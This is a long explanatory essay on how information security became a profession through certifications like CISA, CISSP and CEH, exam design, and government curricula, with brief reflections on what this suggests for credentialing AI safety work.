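# How information security became a profession and what that suggests for AI safety work

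## What makes an occupation a profession?

Information security is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who try to steal, alter or disable them. In the 1960s it was a task for a few military researchers, auditors and hobbyists. The occupation now has its own exams, degrees, hiring rules and published statements of what practitioners should know. AI safety work, which aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, is much younger. There are plans to credential its practitioners, and the history of information security offers evidence on how such plans turn out.

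A profession is an occupation that controls, to some degree, who may do its work and by what standards. Professionalisation is the process of gaining that control. The National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of a 2013 American study of the security workforce, lists six marks of a professional: passing a test of knowledge or performance, studying the field's intellectual basis, completing a sustained period of mentored practice, continuing education, holding a licence from a formal authority, and being subject to ethical standards, with enforcement up to removal from the profession. A field with all six is almost certainly a profession, but a field that lacks some of them can still be one.

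### Certification, licence and accreditation

These three credentials differ mainly in what a person or organisation without them may not do.

Certification is a private body's statement that a person has met its requirements, usually by passing an exam. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses* explains that certification carries no legal authority to work, and gives the project manager's certificate as one example. Someone without that certificate may still manage projects but may not claim to hold it.

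A licence is legal permission to do work that is otherwise prohibited. For example, where the law requires a cosmetology licence, cutting hair for money without one is an offence. The economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, made the same distinction between licensing and certification, although he had in mind certification by a government agency. In most American states at the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could put "CPA" after their names.

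Accreditation is a higher body's approval of an organisation. The international standard reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Accreditation* restricts the word to bodies that assess conformity with a standard and excludes its use for persons. UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation* describes a typical case, in which the British accreditation body checks that organisations issuing certificates are competent to do so. Ordinary usage is wider and includes schools and degree courses. Lack of accreditation does not in itself prevent a medical school from teaching anyone it chooses, but the school must not advertise an approval it lacks.

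A professional body's list of approved schools is mostly harmless on its own, but it gains force when other rules refer to it. Friedman pointed out that in almost every state a doctor needed a licence, only graduates of approved medical schools could get one, and the list of approved schools was nearly always the one drawn up by a council of the American Medical Association. During the depression of the 1930s, the council wrote to the schools that they were admitting more students than they could properly train. Within a year or two, every school had cut its intake.

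Certification can similarly become a requirement without any law, since employers may insist on a legally optional certificate when hiring. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks workers whether their job requires a credential, it counts employers' requirements as well as legal ones.

A certificate also differs from a certification, though practitioners seldom observe the distinction in speech. Strictly speaking, a certificate records that somebody finished a course and learned its content, and it lasts for life. A certification expires unless the holder renews it, and the issuer can withdraw it for misconduct.

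Computing is unusual in how it uses these instruments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* gives the following shares of American workers:

| Occupation | Certification only | Licence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 2.5% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 3.8% | 71.3% | 24.9% |
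| Legal | 2.4% | 59.8% | 37.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 3.3% | 19.1% | 77.6% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.9% | 6.4% | 86.7% |

Computer and mathematical work is the only occupational group in the data where people with only a certification outnumber people with a licence. Nearly seven in eight have neither. The share who hold a licence, 6.4%, probably overstates how much of the work requires one, because the survey counts any occupational licence a person holds. A computer technician who is also a licensed estate agent, for example, would be included.

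### How occupations become professions

Sociologists have given at least three accounts of how an occupation acquires this apparatus. In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Harold Wilensky (1964) studied the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. People start doing the work full time. Somebody founds a training school, and universities start teaching the subject. Practitioners form local associations and then a national one, campaign for a licensing law, and adopt a formal code of ethics. Newer occupations often took these steps out of order, which Wilensky attributed to the struggles over power and status found in every line of work.

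Some people read this as a recipe. Sixteen years later, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) recalled his astonishment at how many leaders of professional associations had asked him to solve their problem of achieving professional status. He declined. He thought his most original theme was the kind of knowledge an occupation has. Laymen feel they already possess knowledge that is too general, while knowledge that is too narrow and specific is "easily programmed" and takes no long training to apply. The best basis for claiming exclusive authority is a mix of what people learn from books and what they learn only in supervised practice. Wilensky expected very few occupations to reach the standing of medicine or law. On this view, an occupation can build the school, the association and the code and still not become a profession, so having these institutions is only weak evidence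 that it has become one.

Magali Sarfatti Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), describes a profession as a project in which practitioners organise to turn scarce knowledge into control of a market and, with it, income and social standing. Expert advice is intangible, and buyers will not recognise it as one product while every seller means something different by it. The organisers therefore first standardise the sellers, through common training and exams, and then seek the state's backing for the standard. *Professional Licensure, Organizational Behavior, and the Public Interest* fits this account. It treats licensing, certification and the accreditation of courses as parts of one system, and observes that professions have traditionally sought exclusive control of each part.

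A researcher following Larson's account would ask who campaigned for a credential and who wrote the exam. The answers are less help in judging whether the credential did any good, since a self-interested campaign can still produce a sound exam.

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) observes that occupations develop in competition with one another for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a given kind of problem. A later review, also called *The system of professions*, gives the examples of psychotherapists, who took over work from clergy, and lawyers and accountants, who settled on a division of work. New technology can weaken an existing claim or create work that no occupation yet claims, as computers did. Abbott reserved the word profession for occupations that can use abstract knowledge to take on new kinds of problems. But codifying that knowledge can reduce skilled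 work to clerical work, as happened when librarians codified cataloguing, previously an esoteric skill.

The reviewer found the theory good at explaining the past but doubted its use for forecasting. It has many variables and no formula for weighting them, so one can predict where occupations will clash but not which will win. Predicting the clashes is still useful for AI safety. Security testers, machine-learning researchers and auditors could each plausibly claim the work of testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and whoever writes the first widely accepted exam will help settle which of them does it.

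### The economics of credentials

Economists start with the buyer's difficulty in judging quality. When a company commissions a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into its systems and find their weaknesses, it often cannot tell whether a short list of findings means strong defences or a lazy tester. George Akerlof argued that dishonest or poor sellers can destroy such a market by driving out the good ones.

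Suppose testers vary evenly in skill, so that they could earn anywhere from nothing to $1,200 a day in other work, and each tester's work is worth one and a half times that amount to a client. If clients could see each tester's skill, every tester would find work at a price that suited both sides. But clients know only the average. At $1,200 a day, every tester offers their services. The average tester could earn $600 elsewhere, so the work is worth $900 on average, and clients will pay no more than that. Testers who can earn more than $900 elsewhere then leave, which lowers average outside earnings to $450 and the average value of the work to $675. Clients cut their price again, and the best remaining testers leave after each cut until there is no market.

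If a rule now bars the third of testers whose skill is worth less than $400, the average for those who remain is $800. Their work is worth $1,200 to the client, and at that price even the best of them will stay, so the remaining two thirds all find work.

This is the case for a minimum standard. Hayne Leland analysed such standards in 1979, using licensing as the main example, and concluded that they raise welfare in a number of cases but are not generally the best possible remedy. Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Our example shows the temptation. If the bar rises to $900, the remaining testers average $1,050, and clients who are short of testers will pay up to $1,575. Testers above the bar are better off, but the higher bar excludes those between $400 and $900, whose work was worth more to clients than it cost.

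The argument depends on the best testers also having the best alternatives. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that hidden quality is a general problem, but found that several of the other conclusions, including that quality will generally be under-supplied, fail if suppliers' opportunity costs are decreasing. A minimum standard may or may not help, and buyers' inability to judge quality does not alone justify one.

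In Michael Spence's theory of signalling, credentials serve a different purpose, which is to show employers which workers are more able. Suppose able workers produce 2 and less able workers 1, and employers pay 2 to anyone who has passed an exam and 1 to everyone else. Passing an exam of difficulty *y* takes effort equivalent to *y* in wages for a less able candidate, but only *y*/2 for an able one. Passing raises a candidate's wage by 1, so the less able stay away if *y* is above 1, and the able sit the exam if *y*/2 is below 1, or *y* is below 2. Any exam with a difficulty between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even if nothing on the syllabus is useful at work.

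If the case for minimum standards is right, clients should receive better work after a standard arrives, largely because the weakest practitioners have left. Buyers with little expertise should gain most, and the National Academies study described certification as especially helpful to small organisations whose hiring managers know little about security. If Spence is right, people with the credential should outperform people without it, but studying for it should not make anyone better at the job, and employers who can watch candidates work should give it little weight.

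The case against credentials also starts from the fact that practitioners have a stronger interest in their trade's rules than customers do. Barbers turn up when legislators discuss barbering because they think about it every day, while their customers think about it a few times a year. Friedman inferred that practitioners will "inevitably press" to turn registration into certification and certification into licensing, until they control entry to their own trade. He did not accuse them of plotting. In his account, doctors sincerely want high standards, but can insist on first-rate care to the point where some patients get none. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an early study that drew on Illinois records from the 1950s, reported that complaints about unlicensed practice did not come from consumers. It described the evidence that trades ran their licensing laws to favour practitioners'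 incomes as convincing, though informal. Morris Kleiner later used data to compare pay, prices and quality where the law requires a licence and where it does not.

If these critics are right, a new requirement should reduce the number of entrants and raise prices without a matching gain in quality. The demand for the requirement should come from practitioners, and its terms should grow stricter over time. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) offer some support for the idea that requirements keep tightening. They think sweeping accounts of change in the American professions understate how far professional regulation reinforces itself. Still, "inevitably" looks too strong, since security workers have had general certificates such as the CISSP for decades and no general licensing law has followed.

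Friedman objected much less to certification than to licensing, because customers who find certified practitioners too expensive can hire someone else. That safeguard fails when a government department or a large employer requires the certificate for a job. Better work, a useful signal of skill and a restricted supply would all raise certificate holders' pay, so higher pay alone does not show which of them is responsible.

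### The occupations compared

Attackers exploit flaws in how people design, build, configure and run information systems, and security workers are involved at every stage. Some design networks and decide who may have access to what. Others install updates, watch for signs of intrusion and respond when one occurs. Penetration testers look for weaknesses before an attacker does, forensic specialists reconstruct what happened, auditors check controls against a standard, and managers decide which risks to accept. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) concluded that the field was too broad and diverse to treat as a single occupation, and that its parts had not yet settled into specific professions. A credential that suits forensic specialists, who may have to testify in court, may not suit people who configure firewalls, for example.

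AI safety work is at least as mixed. AI red-teamers try to make a system behave harmfully or fail, for instance by getting it to give dangerous instructions, so that its developers can fix the fault. AI safety engineers build and test the training methods, safeguards and monitoring meant to prevent such behaviour. Alignment researchers study how to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend and how to detect when it does not. Because much of what they produce is new methods and findings, their work is hard to examine against a fixed syllabus. Third-party auditors work for outside organisations and check developers' safety claims and practices, including those for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. One person may do several of these jobs, but the economic case for a credential differs between them. A laboratory that hires an alignment researcher has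 experts who can read the candidate's papers, whereas the public and most officials, like Akerlof's buyers, have no comparable way to judge an auditor.

Anyone judging a credential in either field has to find out whether it raised the quality of the work and whether it restricted who does the work or what the work covers. Evidence of higher quality has to come from the work itself, such as weaknesses found or harm prevented, and has to separate what the credential taught people from what they could already do. Cost and experience requirements can keep capable people out, and the work can narrow if practitioners learn only what the exam tests, a risk the National Academies study called ossification. If a credential both raises quality and restricts who does the work, as the $400 floor did for the imaginary testers, the judgment depends on whether the gain was worth the people it excluded.

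## How did computer security get its first certificates?

Computer security became a distinct kind of work in the late 1960s, when many people began using one machine at the same time. Until then, a military base could protect a computer mainly by keeping it in a guarded building. Time-sharing systems let people run programs from terminals that might be miles away, so a guard at the door no longer knew who was using the machine.

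In October 1967 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force on computer security, led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military. Its members came mostly from intelligence agencies, defence contractors, computer firms and universities, and none came from a bank, insurer or accountancy firm. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) set out technical and administrative safeguards, including a procedure for certifying a computer system, though not the people who ran it. Officials classified the report because readers might have taken it for government policy. They declassified it in 1975, and RAND reissued it for a wider public in 1979, so for most of the 1970s companies that were moving their customers' records onto computers generally could not read it.

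Robert Johnston learned computer security in the Army. He told the historian Yost (2013), in *An Interview with Robert E. Johnston*, that a data centre on Okinawa had mistakenly printed the island's entire atomic bomb inventory and sent the 67 boxes of paper for disposal without ordering their destruction. The disposal agency sold the paper to local traders, who wrapped their goods in it. Johnston, a programmer with 17 weeks' training, offered to write procedures for the data centre, and the Navy soon asked him to look over its computers as well.

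He went on to manage security for the insurance company Travelers, without a degree. He recalled that military and university research had little effect on industry because the few people who looked at it found it too narrow. When he began collecting articles on the subject, he found six or seven a year in the whole trade press. Practitioners therefore taught one another. The Computer Security Institute's first conference, in the mid-1970s, drew a little over 200 people, and by the 1980s its conferences drew more than 1,000. Johnston organised the workshops, as many as 48 at a conference, and taught a popular one on how to become a computer security officer.

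### The auditors' exam

Computer auditors had an exam 13 years before security managers did. Once companies kept their accounts on computers, auditors had to judge whether those records were reliable, with little guidance on how to do it. In the late 1960s a group in Los Angeles began to compare methods over dinner. "Everyone was flying by the seat of their pants," recalled Eugene Frank, who worked at the aerospace company Rockwell International. Frank and six others incorporated the Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association, later renamed ISACA, in October 1969, according to ISACA's account of its founders.

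The association nearly failed twice. Most of its board resigned in 1971, and it did nothing until Frank revived it the next year. In 1975 it published *Control Objectives*, a guide to good practice, and in 1978 it announced a credential, the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA). A year later its foundation was close to bankruptcy and needed a $10,000 grant from the association. Fundraisers and publication sales turned that grant into $1.2 million of revenue by 1980, according to ISACA's timeline. The first CISA exam followed in 1981, and more than 200 people earned the certificate. According to an anniversary editorial from ISACA, the purpose was credibility. Books, tapes and conferences could spread knowledge, but members of a new occupation also needed a way to show outsiders that they had it.

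Managers of guards, locks and alarms had started their own certification a little earlier. ASIS, an association of these managers, presented the first Certified Protection Professional certificate to its president from the previous year, according to its *April 2019 Flashback September 1978* (2019). 47 people took the first exam, which was held after the ceremony.

Corporate computer security managers organised last. In 1982 a group in California started what became the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA). Harold "Hal" Tipton, an early member, was the first director of computer security at Rockwell, where Frank had worked. iTnews' *Hal Tipton, Father of CISSP, dies at 89* lists Tipton as president of the Los Angeles chapter in 1984 and of the national organisation from 1987 to 1989. ISSA gave its members meetings and contacts, but they still had no certificate of their own.

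### Five years to an exam

By the 1980s some of the people who hired security managers wanted a certification too. Johnston told Yost that business managers at conferences kept asking for one "like there is for auditors", so that they would know an applicant had the basic skills. Like the buyers in Akerlof's market, they had trouble judging quality in advance.

Practitioners worried instead about how to separate professionals from amateurs. William Murray, a leader among the data-processing auditors, recalled proposing a certificate for this purpose in the mid-1980s, when hackers were making headlines. In *The Paradoxical Authority of the Certified Ethical Hacker*, the technology scholar Slayton traces the idea to the audit community, which modeled it on the Certified Public Accountant.

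Friedman expected practitioners to press for credentials and customers to stay uninvolved. If Johnston remembers correctly, employers, the customers in this case, pressed for them too. Johnston is not a neutral witness, having held the certificate for two decades and worked for the body that issues it, but he had no obvious reason to credit employers with the idea.

In November 1988 the computer security group of the Data Processing Management Association, a society of computing managers, called several associations together. By mid-1989 they had founded the International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, then written (ISC)² and now ISC2. The auditors' association took part, and Tipton was one of the founders. With a joint body, employers would not have to work out how each association's certificate compared with the others when judging applicants.

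*Professional Certification for Information Systems Security Practitioners* (Fites, 1990) described how the new organization would help the field. Its exam would measure competence and help skilled people stand out. Novices would get a defined body of knowledge and study guides, employers would make better hiring decisions, and the occupation would gain prestige. Fites expected the first exam by September 1991 and ended by appealing for cooperation and money.

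The consortium missed that date by about two and a half years. It first had to agree on what to examine, and a committee began work on the Common Body of Knowledge in 1990 and finished a first version in 1992. The exam for the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) followed in 1994. According to *Harold F. Tipton* (2007), a biography on the personal website buresund.nu, Tipton and other volunteers did the work, and security managers from the US Postal Service took the first exams that spring. Reliance on volunteers and a shortage of money probably explain much of the delay. The target was also optimistic, given that the auditors had needed three years from announcement to exam even with a guide to good practice already in print.

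The first people to hold the CISSP did not have to pass the exam. Johnston got his in September 1994 based on his experience. He and the other early holders investigated further candidates for admission without the exam and recommended whom to accept. When the test was ready, they took it too, without risking their certificates, so that the consortium could see how experienced practitioners performed. Johnston did not know how the first dozen holders were chosen.

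Something like this is hard to avoid, because a new exam has to be tried out on people somebody already considers competent. But the exam then depends on who was chosen first. If the first dozen were mostly managers from large companies, they would tend to recognise competence in other managers like themselves, and questions that those managers answered well would look like good questions.

ISC2's *30 year anniversary of CISSP* (2024) reports nearly 50 CISSP holders in the first year and more than 165,000 thirty years later, which is average growth of about 31% a year. Hiring rules account for part of the increase, including the US Defense Department's decision to list the CISSP for its own security staff. In Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference 2014* (2014), W. Hord Tipton (no relation to Hal Tipton), then the head of ISC2, said that a certificate once "nice to have" had become mandatory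 for most government security jobs.

### The exams that followed

The CISSP was a broad exam with a strong business emphasis, which was part of its appeal to employers. Slayton gives the example of Steve Akridge, who retired from the Navy in 1995 as a chief cryptologist after twenty years' service. Nobody doubted his technical skill, but companies wanted proof that he could deal with commercial problems. The exam's breadth also left room for other organisations to sell certifications. By October 2003, *Certification Magazine* listed 56 security certifications independent of any manufacturer and 20 tied to one.

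The SANS Institute, which trains technical security staff, began developing its own exams around 2000 under the name GIAC. Its advantage was specialisation, since GIAC certificates cover particular technical jobs. A student can take a SANS course and then the matching exam. Even so, according to an undated guide on GIAC's own website, employers asked for the CISSP more often than for any other security certificate. Johnston told Yost that he had avoided SANS courses because SANS had started competing with ISC2, though he found its discussion groups invaluable.

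CompTIA, a trade association for the computing industry, aimed its Security+ exam at beginners. The exam tests general knowledge and does not require years of experience, so it is a plausible first certificate for a technician who wants to move into security.

ISACA already certified auditors through the CISA, and in 2002 it introduced the Certified Information Security Manager (CISM) for managers. That year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate financial controls, and companies turned to ISACA for advice on complying with it. Global Security Mag's *ISACA Celebrates 40th Anniversary in 2009* reports that more than 10,000 people had earned the CISM after six years. The CISA had taken thirty years to reach 60,000.

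The Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) came out of the training business. Intense School, founded by two brothers and their cousin, ran residential boot camps for the CISSP in the late 1990s. It found ISC2 difficult to work with, so it created its own ethical-hacking certificate with help from hackers who had served in the military. Meanwhile, Jay Bavisi, who had trained in law in Britain, founded the International Council of E-Commerce Consultants, or EC-Council, in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. By 2003 EC-Council was offering the CEH. Steven Graham, one of its directors, says in eSecurity Planet's *How to Become a Certified Ethical Hacker* that the organisation saw a gap in the training and certification then on sale.

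EC-Council authorised other companies to teach its course rather than building schools, and by 2007 they were teaching it in more than 60 countries. One of them, Intense School, preferred teaching to building up a certificate's reputation, and by 2009 EC-Council ranked it first among its training centres in North America.

ANSI's *EC Council Certified Ethical Hacker* describes the CEH's purpose as setting minimum standards for specialists in ethical hacking. Slayton found that penetration testers had not asked for it and were not its main market. EC-Council was selling to any professional who might benefit from learning to think like a hacker. In Larson's account of professions, practitioners organise to control their own market. This fits the founding of ISC2 fairly well, but not the CEH, which training entrepreneurs saw as a product. Working hackers were unenthusiastic about the certificate.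 Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, said that such courses taught material that was already well known, although an employer might use the certificate to weed out applicants.

### From a survey to a pass mark

A well-made certification exam starts with a job-task analysis, a survey that asks practitioners which tasks they perform, how often, and how much harm would follow from doing them badly. The exam body turns the answers into weights. One simple method multiplies the average rating for frequency by the average rating for importance:

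| Task | Frequency (1–5) | Importance (1–5) | Product | Share of exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing who has access to what | 4 | 4 | 16 | 40% |
| Writing and enforcing policy | 3.5 | 4 | 14 | 35% |
| Responding to intrusions | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25% |

These figures are invented, but they show how much each topic's share depends on who answers. People who mostly write policy would raise the share for policy, and people who mostly respond to intrusions would raise the share for incident response.

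The weights become the blueprint, which sets how many questions each subject gets. On an exam with 200 scored questions, the table would give 80 to access, 70 to policy and 50 to intrusions. The CISSP has covered a similar range of subjects under fewer and fewer headings. A 1993 article by Hal Tipton listed 17 specialty areas. Redmond Channel Partner's *Become the Consummate Certified Security Professional* (1999) described an exam with ten domains, 250 multiple-choice questions and a six-hour limit. The number of domains later fell to eight.

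Practitioners then write questions to fit the blueprint, usually with help from specialists in testing. ISC2 had hired a professional testing service by 1999. New questions need a trial before they count. In 2013, according to Johnston, 50 of the 250 CISSP questions were there only so that ISC2 could see how candidates handled them. Examiners learn very little from a question that nearly everyone answers correctly. If strong candidates get a question wrong more often than weak ones, it is probably ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as right.

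The process does not guarantee a sound exam, even from an established body. ISC2 showed Johnston, who by then worked full time in digital forensics, its new forensics certification and how it had been written. He replied that he would never take the test, because it was "so baseless as to be ridiculous".

Many exam bodies then set the pass mark using a method named after the American testing specialist William Angoff. Each judge on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates, which is the imagined candidate's expected score.

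Suppose an exam has three questions, and the judges put the probabilities at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The borderline candidate can expect

0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1 correct answers out of 3,

so the pass mark is 70%. On 200 questions with the same average, it would be 140.

The pass mark depends on who sits on the panel as well as on the questions. Suppose the exam body had recruited more senior specialists, who pictured a stronger borderline candidate and gave estimates of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. These add up to 2.55, which gives a pass mark of 85%, or 170 correct answers out of 200. A panel drawn equally from both groups would set the pass mark at 77.5%, or 155 correct answers. A candidate who scored 160 would be judged competent under the first panel's pass mark and the mixed panel's, but not under the senior panel's.

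Two panels can also set the same passing score while disagreeing about what the job requires. If managers think a minimally competent person has an 80% chance of answering a policy question correctly and a 60% chance on an encryption question, and engineers think the reverse, both panels arrive at 70%. Exam bodies try to limit such differences by training the judges, letting them discuss their estimates and showing them how real candidates performed. This brings the estimates closer together, but the exam body still has to choose the judges.

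The English-language CISSP no longer has a fixed number of questions. In an undated profile, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes it as an adaptive test of 100 to 150 questions with a three-hour limit. The computer chooses each question based on the candidate's answers so far, and estimates the candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions they can handle. The pass mark is a point on this ability scale, and someone still has to decide where to set it. Candidates in seven other languages took the older kind of test, which had 250 questions and a six-hour limit.

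All these versions test people with questions about security work without watching them do it. Practical exams such as the OSCP avoid that problem by having would-be penetration testers break into computers, but each sitting covers fewer subjects.

### From a pass to a title

To become a CISSP, according to ANSI's profile, a candidate must pass an exam and have five years of related work, or four with a degree or another approved credential. Someone who passes without enough experience may use the title Associate of (ISC)² and has six years to gain the rest. Hord Tipton called the CISSP "a minimum competency" and stressed that it was not a ceiling. The experience requirement makes it unsuitable as a first step into the occupation, and the profile is explicit that ISC2 did not design it as one.

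ISC2 also requires an endorsement, in which an existing certificate holder vouches for the candidate's experience. This resembles the inquiries Johnston and his colleagues made about early applicants. An endorsement can expose an invented career and, unlike a multiple-choice test, offers some check on character. People who already know someone in the field can get one more easily.

Candidates agree to a code of ethics, and ISC2 can revoke the certificate of anyone who knowingly breaks it. *My Canons on (ISC)² Ethics* (security curmudgeon, 2011), a critic's commentary, notes that the code rests on four canons, or general principles. In the 1990s, some companies that paid outsiders to attack their systems preferred contractors with the CISSP, because holders had promised to report unlawful activity.

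The effect of such a code depends on how well it is enforced, and the little evidence on enforcement concerns the Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) certificate. In July 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret files from the National Security Agency, held the certificate. Its founders said that holders must follow a code of ethics, and that only one had ever lost the certificate for disclosing confidential information. By then the CEH had been on sale for about ten years. EC-Council probably seldom heard about breaches, though holders may have been unusually discreet.

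A CISSP lasts three years. To renew it, holders must earn 120 continuing education credits in that time and pay an annual fee. Those who do both need not retake the exam. The credits can come from webinars, conferences or courses, so they show that holders have spent time on the subject, but not how much they have learned.

The exam body can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people. According to ISC2's *Why CISSP Is the Gold Standard* (2024), ISC2 was the first information security body to win this accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The CISSP had held it for twenty years by 2024, and the board reviews it every five years. An accreditor examines how the organisation runs its scheme, for example whether it had a defensible method for setting the pass mark, but does not test whether certificate holders do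 better security work than people without the certificate.

### Who pays the examiner

Exam bodies earn money from the people they test. According to ANSI's profile, a CISSP candidate pays $749 to take the exam and, after passing, $125 a year to keep the certificate, so after six years the renewals have cost slightly more than the exam. If all 165,000 holders paid that fee, ISC2 would collect about $20.6 million a year in renewals. ISACA, whose foundation once needed a $10,000 grant to survive, had revenue of about $117 million in 2024 from all its activities.

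Training brings in more money. ISC2 publishes the exam blueprint, offers study guides and practice tests, and sells some instructor-led courses. It also approves outside training companies and warns candidates against unapproved ones. Certificate holders can earn their continuing-education credits through ISC2's own institute. ISC2 therefore both decides what a security professional must know and sells lessons in it, so candidates may pay to learn any subject it adds to the exam.

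The pass mark affects income too. If a stricter standard keeps out 1,000 people who would otherwise have qualified, ISC2 loses $125,000 a year in renewals, less what they spend on retakes. In the short run, an exam body makes more money from a standard that most candidates can eventually meet. Concern for its reputation discourages it from setting the standard too low, because employers place little value on a certificate that anyone can get, and candidates will stop paying for it.

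Certificate holders benefit from keeping the certificate scarce, which was Leland's worry, and ISC2's members elect its board. But ISC2 itself gains from having more holders, and growth from 50 holders to 165,000 makes it unlikely that any attempt to keep the title scarce succeeded. This growth does not prove that the exam became easier, because demand for security staff grew enormously over the same thirty years and would have attracted many candidates at almost any pass mark.

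## Who decided what a security professional must know?

Exam bodies such as ISC2 wrote their lists of subjects for people who already worked in security. Universities needed something they could build a degree on, and in the 1990s they had very little. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, told Congress in 1997 that the United States had only four established research groups in the field. Together they produced about three PhDs a year, not counting cryptography, as he recalled in *Centers of Academic .... Adequacy* (2008), a post on the website of CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre. According to the National Security Agency (NSA), there were no textbooks either.

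Four groups have since written influential accounts of what people in security should know: the NSA, a government-led partnership on the American workforce, a task force of academic societies, and a British project with government funding. They wrote for different purposes and disagree about what the field covers.

### The NSA's list

The NSA began with a document meant for government staff, the *National Training Standard for Information Systems Security (INFOSEC) Professionals*. NSTISSC, a federal committee that set policy for national security systems, issued it in June 1994. The standard fixed the minimum course content for federal employees and contractors who oversaw or managed the security of those systems. They had to reach an "awareness" level in some subjects, which meant knowing the terms and recognising the threats, and a "performance" level in others, which meant being able to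 design, carry out or evaluate security procedures. Much of the content suited a military communications office, including burst transmission, shielding equipment against stray signals, and destroying material in an emergency.

In May 1999 the NSA named seven universities, including Purdue, as Centers of Academic Excellence, using criteria based on these training standards. Under criteria still posted in 2012, NSA officials first had to certify that a university's courses met the 1994 standard and at least one other in the series. The university then needed at least 145 points in areas such as research, teaching staff and partnerships with other colleges. The designation lasted five years.

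Purdue left the programme in 2008. Spafford objected mainly to the word "excellence", because there were 94 centres by then and he thought the country had at most a dozen excellent ones. He also objected that the standards described training for system operators, some of which a commercial course could cover in a few days. His other objection was that a government agency was deciding what universities taught, and he asked whether a mathematics department would design its courses around the needs of tax auditors. In nine years, no Purdue graduate had asked for proof of meeting the standards to satisfy an employer.

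Purdue had less to gain from the designation than almost any other university, because students and employers already knew its reputation. Spafford accepted that the programme was useful to smaller schools and new courses. A former director of another centre, commenting on the post, said the NSA's name had attracted students, but mostly those interested in training and certification. The director's university had reworked its courses to match the standard, moving "from organizing around ideas to organizing around tasks".

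Purdue returned in 2010 under a separate designation for research. In CERIAS's *An Anniversary of Continuing Excellence* (2019), Spafford still considered most of his criticisms valid, but wrote that there was "no denying" that the listed institutions had improved and standardised their programmes. This is better evidence than the agency's own praise because it comes from a critic, although he gave no measurements.

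In late 2012 the NSA announced a replacement for the training standards. The new scheme divided the subject into Knowledge Units, each of which grouped related topics and listed what students should be able to do. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on the National Security Agency and Department of Homeland Security Program* (2015), the agency consulted universities through six workshops and three webinars between January and March 2013. It invited all 181 centres, and just over 70 representatives took part. Congress ordered the review after hearing complaints about the pace and about how academics' input was handled. The department found the units uneven in quality and depth, too technical for students heading into management or law enforcement, and aimed at basic levels of learning. Universities offering graduate degrees had to show that they covered the same elementary units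 as two-year colleges.

The current units address some of these complaints. NSA's *Cyber Defense (CAE-CD) Knowledge Units (KUs)* (2024) names 27 contributors. Five worked for the NSA, nearly all the others came from designated colleges, and none is listed under a private company. Every programme must cover three foundational units and five core units, which can be technical or non-technical. It must also cover optional units chosen from a list of 60, and the number depends on the level of the degree. Courses must cover at least 75% of the topics in each unit. A working group drawn from the colleges reviews the wider requirements every year, according to NSA's *NCAE-C 2025 Designation/Re-designation Requirements* (2025).

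More than 400 institutions now hold a designation, which lets them compete for certain grants but does not guarantee them. From 2001 the Defense Department also tied its own security scholarships to the designated institutions. This made the designation matter more, as a separate rule had done for Friedman's list of approved medical schools, though on a smaller scale. By 2015 the department had supported 593 students and made 180 grants to help centres build up their teaching, or about one grant per centre in fourteen years. Spafford's complaint that the programme brought no money was not true of every university, but most probably received little.

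### Jobs, degrees and a reference book

To build its framework, the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE) analysed the roles that security workers fill and listed the tasks, knowledge and skills that each role needs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, leads NICE in partnership with industry and universities. *Co-evolution of Security's Body of Knowledge and Curricula* (van Oorschot, 2021) gives the framework's definitions: a task is an activity directed at an organisation's objectives, knowledge is a set of concepts a person can retrieve from memory, and a skill is the capacity to perform an observable action. The 2017 edition, published as NIST SP 800-181, sorted the work into seven categories, such as "Protect and Defend" and "Investigate", and 33 specialty areas.

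An employer can use the framework to write a job description or identify the skills a team lacks, and training companies can advertise courses for a particular role. The NSA asks colleges to name the work roles their programmes prepare students for, using either this framework or a Defense Department version. Dkaidek and Rashid warn in *Bridging the Cybersecurity Skills Gap* that a degree built closely around one role could leave graduates without a wider understanding of security.

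Academics wrote CSEC2017 for universities designing whole degrees. They worked as a joint task force of four bodies, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, the two main American computing societies. In 2013 these two societies had treated security as one of 18 areas within a computer science degree. The task force surveyed interested parties around the world, held international workshops and drew on the NICE framework. It divided security by what needs protecting: data, software, components, connections, systems, people, organisations and society. These eight areas contain 55 smaller units.

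CSEC2017 gives a university a syllabus to start from and a way to compare its courses with others. Van Oorschot describes a study that used the eight areas, plus one from NICE, to examine more than 100 master's programmes in 28 European countries. Data security was the best covered, while some topics the researchers thought important, such as security design, got little attention. Formal approval comes from a separate body, ABET, which accredits American engineering and computing degrees. The cybersecurity criteria in its 2019–2020 rules require a set of topics but don't prescribe particular courses.

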